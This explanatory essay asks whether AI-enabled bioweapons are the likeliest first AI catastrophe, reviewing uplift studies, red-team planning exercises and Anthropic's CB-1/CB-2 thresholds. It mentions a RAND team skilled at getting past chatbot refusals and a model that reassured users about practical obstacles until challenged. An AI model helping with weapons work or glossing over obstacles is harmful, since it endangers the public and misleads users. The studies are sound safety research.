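# Are AI-enabled bioweapons the likeliest first AI catastrophe? Uplift studies and the views of biosecurity experts

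## What the claim says and what it assumes

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone releases on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Such attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news report from early 2026, cites Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have warned that AI could make such attacks more common by giving ordinary people knowledge that only specialists had before. This warning often comes with a stronger claim, that a biological attack is the most likely first catastrophe from AI.

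The claim is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet alone. They measure it by comparing people who have AI with a control group that does the same task without it. Novices in these studies have little or no practical laboratory experience. Some studies are done on paper, and others in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. Wet-lab work draws on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists two kinds: technical skill, such as reading the faint visual cues that mark the timing of a reaction, and received wisdom that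 written protocols leave out.

Biological design tools are specialised programs that predict protein structures, design new proteins or estimate the effects of mutations. People without training struggle to use them, whereas chatbots explain known biology to almost anyone. Transformer reports that researchers expect AI agents to start running design tools for users, which would make the distinction between chatbots and design tools less clear.

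### Worst, most worrying and first

Calling a catastrophe the "worst" is a claim about its size. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, divides the feared catastrophes into people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. An AI that nobody could stop might itself use biological weapons, among other means, so loss of control is at least as plausible a worst case as an attack by humans.

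"Most worrying" combines how large a harm would be, how likely it is, and how hard it is to defend against, and people who use the phrase are usually comparing one misuse of AI with another. "First" refers to order in time. Someone can consistently believe that a man-made epidemic is the most worrying misuse of AI, that loss of control would be worse, and that a quite different kind of deadly failure will happen sooner.

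Which catastrophe comes first also depends on how many deaths an event must cause to count. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, so an attack would have to be ten times as deadly to meet a threshold of 50. A fault in vehicle software, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or a military system that selects the wrong target could also kill 50 people. If the threshold is 100,000, most of these no longer qualify, and the short list of remaining candidates includes war, loss of control over AI, a very long failure of essential services, and disease, which can keep spreading after the attack ends.

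If disasters arrive at random and at steady rates, the chance that the biological one comes first is its rate divided by the rate of all AI disasters of that size. To use invented numbers, suppose that at the 50-death threshold biological attacks have a rate of 1% a year and all other AI disasters together have a rate of 9%. Biology then comes first one time in ten. Now suppose that at 100,000 deaths the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%. Biology then comes first two times in three, but the average wait for any disaster of that size is over 300 years, so even the likeliest first catastrophe would probably not happen this century.

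Which AI catastrophe is most likely to come first also depends on whether financial damage counts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet that threshold without killing anyone. An attack counts as AI-enabled here only if it would have failed, done less harm or never started without AI, so using a chatbot to look up what any library holds is not enough.

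### Who has said what

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this warning to the US Senate on July 25, 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI's risks by how soon he expected them. Bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present or imminent. Misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology", would come in two to three years, and loss of control later. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether LLMs could supply the steps of a weapons effort that can't be learned from Google or textbooks. Models at the time supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" if developers did not put suitable guardrails in place.

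When he spoke at the hearing, Amodei gave the same forecast without that condition and said that the medium-term risks "present an alarming combination of imminence and severity". The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He did not say in either version that a biological attack would come first. His sorting of risks by date does imply that biological misuse would become possible before loss of control, but he put cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse in the same period.

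The two to three years in Amodei's forecast of what models would be able to do ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's later judgements of its own models come close to the forecast but don't quite meet it. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. It called the step precautionary. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. "Approaching" that point is weaker than supplying "all the missing pieces", as he had forecast. These judgements also come from the company that made the forecast.

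No AI-enabled biological attack had happened by the time of Transformer's report. This does not refute Amodei's written forecast, which applied to a world without guardrails, because Anthropic and some of its competitors have built them. The known cases of misuse do not confirm the forecast either. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five uses of its models that might have supported work on biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern get around its access controls for research with both peaceful and military uses, but said that they did not show an imminent threat. The people in those two cases were also trained researchers, whereas the 2023 warning was about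 amateurs whom AI would make newly capable.

*The Adolescence of Technology* is the fullest statement of the fear of AI-enabled bioweapons. Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", but he is comparing it only with other ways individuals and small groups could use AI to cause destruction. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. Across millions of people and a few years, though, he sees "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties possibly in the millions. Biology is not his greatest worry about misuse overall, because in the next part of the essay he says we should worry "likely substantially more" about governments and other large actors that might use AI to seize power.

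By June 2026, Amodei saw cybersecurity risks as coming before biological ones. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats the danger to computer security as already present, citing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and adds that "biological risks may soon follow", with serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not far behind. An AI safety expert quoted in Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, implied the same order by warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio".

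Other speakers mostly call the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons "serious". OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its future models would carry a higher risk of aiding the development of biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). OpenAI's plan from a year later, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), lists deliberate misuse alongside natural outbreaks and accidental releases as biological threats, and does not rank biology against other dangers from AI. When Axios privately asked AI leaders which AI risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen, though Axios added that "this isn't a likely scenario." In June 2026, five AI leaders, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons.

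Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest to saying "first". At a company town hall early in 2026, he said that if something went visibly and badly wrong with AI that year, biology was a reasonable bet for what it would be. His guess was about the kind of disaster and leaves open how likely any disaster was.

### The argument in five premises

None of these speakers lays the argument out as a chain. Put in order, the version that ends in "first" needs all of the following:

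1. Some people want to cause mass death by disease.
2. What stops them is a lack of knowledge or skill.
3. AI supplies what they lack.
4. The remaining steps, and society's defences, would not stop them.
5. All this happens before any other AI disaster of the same size.

Amodei argues for the first two assumptions together. Mass destruction takes motive and ability, and he thinks the same person rarely has both. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has neither the skill nor the discipline. If a chatbot guided the loner through the work, as technical support guides a customer through a repair, the loner could gain the ability without the education and career that normally come with it.

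The historical cases partly fit the claim. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in 1995. It had also tried to produce biological agents but failed, even though one of its senior members had trained in virology. This shows that the motive in premise 1 exists. It is harder to say whether better information would have made the biological programme succeed, because a group can fail as easily from a lack of practical skill, equipment or organisation as from a lack of information.

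Sceptics of premise 2 point to the number of people who already have the skill. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that trained biologists hardly ever want to carry out an attack, but much weaker evidence about everyone else, the group Amodei has in mind. Batalis concludes more modestly that there are too few attacks on record to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

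Amodei thinks the strongest objection is that violent people may not want to use a bioweapon. It could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and it would take months of work by people who tend to have little patience. He replies that motives change, that organised terrorists do have patience, and that the wrong combination has to occur only once. These points support taking precautions, but a claim about what comes first also needs at least a rough date, which they don't provide.

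Premise 3 is the one that uplift experiments test, and its truth may depend on who "they" are. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, because a disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. An argument about experts concerns a few people who are already close to being able to make a bioweapon, while an argument about novices concerns far more people who are much further from that ability. Evidence for one argument doesn't automatically support the other.

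Premise 4 covers everything that AI cannot do by giving advice. An attacker has to get through every stage of a weapons effort: planning, acquiring material, production and release. OpenAI writes that "biology is physical" because beneficial research depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, and an attacker depends on much the same things. Anthropic answers that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has lowered some of the material barriers. The premise also covers defences. Some AI companies run filters that block dangerous answers, but others do not. Amodei observed in January 2026 that nothing obliged a company to keep them. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. How far the need for laboratory skill holds attackers back is a separate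 dispute.

The first four premises, if true, make an attack a serious possibility. They don't support the fifth, which is a comparison and needs evidence about everything else AI might do. For example, AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale. Amodei gives them less attention than biology partly because they are much less likely to kill people, but that concerns how severe a catastrophe would be and doesn't show which kind would come first.

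### Large multiples of small numbers

Reports of uplift usually give a multiple. Amodei, for instance, writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested LLMs were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A multiple measures relative uplift, but the danger to the public depends on the absolute uplift, which is the number of percentage points by which the chance of success rises, and on how many people receive that uplift.

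In an invented example, a would-be attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of getting through planning, 1 in 5 of acquiring material, 1 in 100 of managing production and 1 in 10 of carrying out the release, which multiply to an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. If AI made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would double to 2 in 10,000. That is a relative uplift of 100%, but the absolute risk would still be small. With five attempts a year, the expected interval between successful attacks would fall from 2,000 years to 1,000.

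It also matters which stage AI helps with. In this example, perfect planning would at most double the total, because planning was never the main obstacle. AI that raised the chance of succeeding at production from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would multiply the total by ten.

A small uplift can do more damage than a large one if enough people receive it. Suppose 20,000 people a year attempt an attack, and AI raises each one's chance of success by a tenth, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. Expected successes rise from 2 a year to 2.2, which is one additional attack every five years. In the earlier case, doubling the chance for five attackers added one attack every 2,000 years.

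AI may also change how many people try to build a bioweapon, since few people attempt a project that looks hopeless. If a hundred times as many people try, the expected number of attacks rises a hundredfold even if each person's chance of success stays the same. An experiment that gives volunteers a task and scores the results can estimate the change in success, but because the volunteers were recruited, it cannot show how many people would try on their own.

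## What tests of planning and knowledge have found

Several studies have used written or computer-based tasks to test the third premise, that AI supplies what would-be attackers lack. They measured knowledge and planning, not laboratory skill. The 2023 and 2024 tests used models that are long out of date, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, though they show how easily a small study can miss an effect.

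### A class exercise and a red-team study

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, devised the first of these tests for a class. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and several others. Safeguards rarely hindered the groups, and within the hour the chatbots had named four viruses that experts regard as possible pandemic threats and explained in general terms how someone might obtain them.

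Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make such agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, "as soon as they are credibly identified". The exercise is too weak to support that. It had no control group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody knows how much the chatbots added. Each group reported its own findings, and nobody scored them. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. They also judged that chatbots could not yet enable a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic. By their account, one of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but it was out of reach for non-scientists, and the other three were much less certain to cause one.

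*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, added the missing comparison between planning with and without an LLM. It reports a red-team study, in which researchers play the attacker. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack for one of four fictional groups, such as a doomsday cult. For each group, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an LLM, each using a different one. Most teams included someone with relevant biology experience. They had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated how feasible each plan was on a nine-point scale. The study combined the two kinds of rating into one viability score using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when a plan is strong in one area and weak in the other.

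Plans made with an LLM scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan came close to being workable. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of summer 2023 could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack.

But twelve plans are too few to reliably detect a modest effect. A study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, also falls when scores vary a lot for other reasons, and the plans made with an LLM scored anywhere from 1.98 to 5.11. By a calculation from the published scores, a difference had to reach about 1 point to be statistically significant, and the true effect had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points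 to a gain of about 0.8. The study would have detected a chatbot that turned hopeless plans into good ones, but it would most likely have missed one that raised a typical plan from 3.5 to 4.

Results from three extra teams, all with LLMs, suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two of the teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals and scored highest, at 5.24. Its plan was scored without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and RAND attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of published research. One of the two LLMs in the study refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the main result partly reflects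 the safeguards of 2023.

### OpenAI's study and the quarrel over significance

A larger study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came out the same month. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

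Participants had up to five hours to answer five written questions, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Most took about three hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively, but this may partly be because chatbots write long answers with details that a person would leave out. GPT-4 saved neither group any time.

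OpenAI called the gains a mild uplift at most and reported that none of them was statistically significant. The lack of significance depends on a correction for running many tests. If a researcher runs ten independent tests of things that have no effect, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. OpenAI applied the correction to separate tests of every measure for each task and each group. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

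Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the analysis in the footnote was right and the one in the headline was wrong. He said the correction is meant for researchers who test many possible effects without a prior hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, so in his view it needed no correction. Marcus added that on each of the five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, which would happen by luck only one time in 32.

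Marcus is right about the main question. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. His supporting figures are weaker. The one-in-32 calculation treats the five tasks as independent, but the same 50 biologists did all five, so a few strong people in one group could raise its scores on every task. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the high score, against one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about one time in six. GPT-4 probably gave trained biologists a real but modest advantage at answering written questions. The study was too small to show whether it helped students.

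OpenAI wanted the test to work as a tripwire, but it could not say how large a gain in written accuracy would be dangerous. Its researchers were also struck by how much dangerous information was already online, and suspected that laboratory access and expertise were greater obstacles. By 2025 the company's assessment had changed. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology because of the risk that it could meaningfully help novices.

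### Novices with the models of 2025

The best evidence that LLMs help novices with written and computer-based biology tasks comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the study's 57 participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did long computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without LLMs. Participants with LLMs could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

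Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. But about 5% of answers were correct without LLMs and a little over 17% with them, which is closer to 3.4 times as many. The larger figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the range given with it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and here they were about 0.05 without LLMs and about 0.2 with them. The uplift is large by either measure, and the study was able to detect it. Novices with the best models of mid-2025 still got more than 80% of the questions wrong.

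Novices with LLMs nevertheless beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with LLMs, while experts without LLMs scored 22%. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology set, 33% to 25%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the questions were hard enough that most experts failed most of them.

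LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices who used LLMs. Some novices apparently overruled good answers or asked poor questions, so the study measured less uplift than the models could have provided. Novices who trusted the models more tended to score higher. But when novices with LLMs said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, and someone relying on such answers through a long project would not know which ones to discard.

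LLMs did not help on one set of tasks, a long exercise in virology design. The control group scored 58% and the LLM group 53%. All participants had received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers suspect that this removed the step where an LLM saves the most effort, finding the right source. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from faster searching. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions makes the virology result less reliable.

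The study's main statistical weakness is that the results for six of the eight sets of tasks come from the ten people in the first group. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they were novices in biology but perhaps better than average at using chatbots. Almost 90% of those with LLMs indicated no difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take the results to mean that LLMs may be eroding the barrier of specialised and tacit knowledge, but a test of written answers cannot establish this. A separate trial by the research group Active Site had novices work in a real laboratory.

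### Anthropic's tests and thresholds

RAND and OpenAI asked whether they could show that an LLM helped, while in 2025 Anthropic asked whether it could show that its new model did not help too much. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, along with expert red-teaming and automated tests of virology knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say the planning trials showed notable uplift, but they also complain that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The tests did not settle whether Opus 4 helped too much, so Anthropic gave it stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, in May 2025. Because Anthropic was trying to rule out uplift rather than demonstrate it, a small, noisy trial was a reason to add safeguards, whereas in 2024 it had led researchers to report no significant effect.

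Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

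In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial where people used the model to write a virology protocol, a set of laboratory instructions. An outside summary, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, reports that the protocols contained 4.3 critical failures on average, so they were far from ready to follow. Anthropic still concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, because its advice could save even experts a good deal of time. The company has treated its leading models the same way since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, states that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. The claim that recent models "reach CB-1" is therefore partly a finding and partly a precaution. On an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself, against an expert average of 22%.

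The CB-2 threshold is harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 that year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, records that CB-2 used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, looks harder to meet, because a model can assist a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it.

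Anthropic relied mainly on human judgement to assess Mythos 5.1. Experts developed attack scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading specialist). No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

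A second exercise asked teams to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each of the five teams paired a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using LLMs, and had 16 hours. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that expertise may not remain a barrier, but it does not settle CB-2. The specialists were not world leaders, and every team had the model, so nobody measured how well either kind of team would have done without it.

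Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short because of weaknesses in its thinking. The model rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it, and some of the quantities it gave were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew the subject caught such errors, but others carried them forward. This favours experts and is a reason to doubt that a high score on a knowledge test means an amateur could carry out a whole project.

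In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, with strong biology safeguards on Fable, which is open to everyone. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the test results. Teams again had 16 hours, this time to work on harmless problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

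Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with that decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Other outside reviewers accepted the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but objected to how Anthropic reached it. The verdict depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and a panel of three chemists whose scores differ as widely as 0 and 3 gives little assurance. The consultancy Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise, and independent experts graded it. Anthropic also brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to test whether the model could speed up AI research, but it reported no third-party assessment of the biological verdict. The reviewers proposed that an outside body should at least see all the unpublished data and publish its own conclusion.

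## Whether laboratory skill is the real barrier

Sceptics of the bioweapons warning think that written tests measure the easy part of making a bioweapon. The fullest case for this view comes from two US scholars, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and Kathleen Vogel in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Both interviewed scientists who had worked on bioweapons, including veterans of the Soviet programme. They conclude that money, equipment and documents did not yield weapons unless a programme also had experienced staff and an organisation that let people learn from each other.

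### The record of weapons programmes

When the Soviet Union moved production of one biological weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant received the written procedures but still needed staff from the old site and years more work. Iraq's programme had state funding and scientists with foreign doctorates, but it made only crude products. Vogel also studied an American team that announced in 2002 that it had built a virus from synthetic DNA. The method was published, but one step depended on a preparation that often failed even in experienced laboratories, and newcomers learned it by working beside someone who could do it.

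AI would affect some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes judgement that experts could write down but rarely do from bodily skill and from knowledge that a team holds only collectively. An LLM could plausibly supply the judgement and might stand in for a missing specialist, but it cannot practise a physical skill for someone or make a team cooperate.

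The sceptics' main example outside governments is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with wealth, thousands of followers and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spray biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. Ouagrham-Gormley blames the cult's organisation as much as the science. The leaders valued devotion above competence, secrecy kept members from sharing what they knew, and the virologist in charge of the biological work had never finished his doctorate.

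The Aum case is less clear than sceptics sometimes suggest. One of the bacteria that the cult sprayed was a harmless strain that vaccine makers use, and nobody has established whether Aum chose it by mistake or could get nothing else. If it was a mistake, better information might have prevented it. But better information would not have fixed the cult's secrecy or bad management, and Aum might still have failed for those or other reasons.

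### The reply that skill can be put into words

Roger Brent, a molecular biologist, and Greg McKelvey reject this line of argument. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for RAND, they warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without a teacher, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Drawing on this case and on past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, they list the elements that make a technical project succeed and argue that an LLM can describe them in words.

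The Norwegian case answers one sceptical point by showing that a lone attacker can have the patience for months of unfamiliar technical work, which is more than Amodei's "disturbed loner" would manage without help. It is weaker evidence about biology, because biological agents, unlike chemicals, can die if handled badly or be contaminated and outgrown by other organisms. Aum offers a more direct comparison, since the cult made a chemical weapon but failed at biological ones with the same money and leaders. One bomber's success also gives little indication of how many others tried and gave up.

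Brent and McKelvey's second piece of evidence comes from conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that existing models could guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. The conversations are not enough to support that conclusion, because experts asked the questions and judged the answers, whereas a novice would have to do both and then carry out the work.

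Jia and colleagues, who write for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that Kevin Esvelt co-founded, make a more careful version of the reply. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the quickly learned skills, so critics who speak of a single barrier overstate it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Most of those people had teachers, however, and Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel dispute the claim about the simplest routes.

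### What a test of troubleshooting can show

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the largest laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialties. SecureBio has since reported that an unreleased model beat every expert in its comparison.

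The test is relevant to tacit knowledge because its questions call for advice that a student would normally get from a supervisor. A high score shows that a model can identify a fault when someone has described it well, but even an LLM with a perfect score can fail to help someone who never asks the right question. In the laboratory, a novice must first notice that something is wrong, then describe it, judge whether the advice makes sense, and carry it out by hand.

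Tests of this kind also become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test items are no longer useful for assessing new models. A set of hard items still is, and recent models have improved most on those. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory and found them workable. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used LLMs also had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But sceptics say that good instructions were never enough.

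### The laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least that favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Experts also advised participants who got stuck, so neither figure shows what people could do alone.

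In the pilot, researchers saw an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The version in the final study no longer made that mistake, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. A random half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Participants received training only in safety and the general use of LLMs. They were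 given goals but had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used an LLM. Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board.

Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the "core" tasks. The figures below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

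| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with LLMs and five without. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where LLM users had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, it was wider (79.7% with LLMs, 62.5% without) and statistically significant, but that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many the researchers ran.

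The cell-growing result complicates both sides of the argument. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without an LLM succeeded. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. It also means that novices could already get much of the help people fear from AI on the internet.

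### How much help the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Actual success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a calculation from the published counts, such a doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. Its results make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not show that LLMs made no difference.

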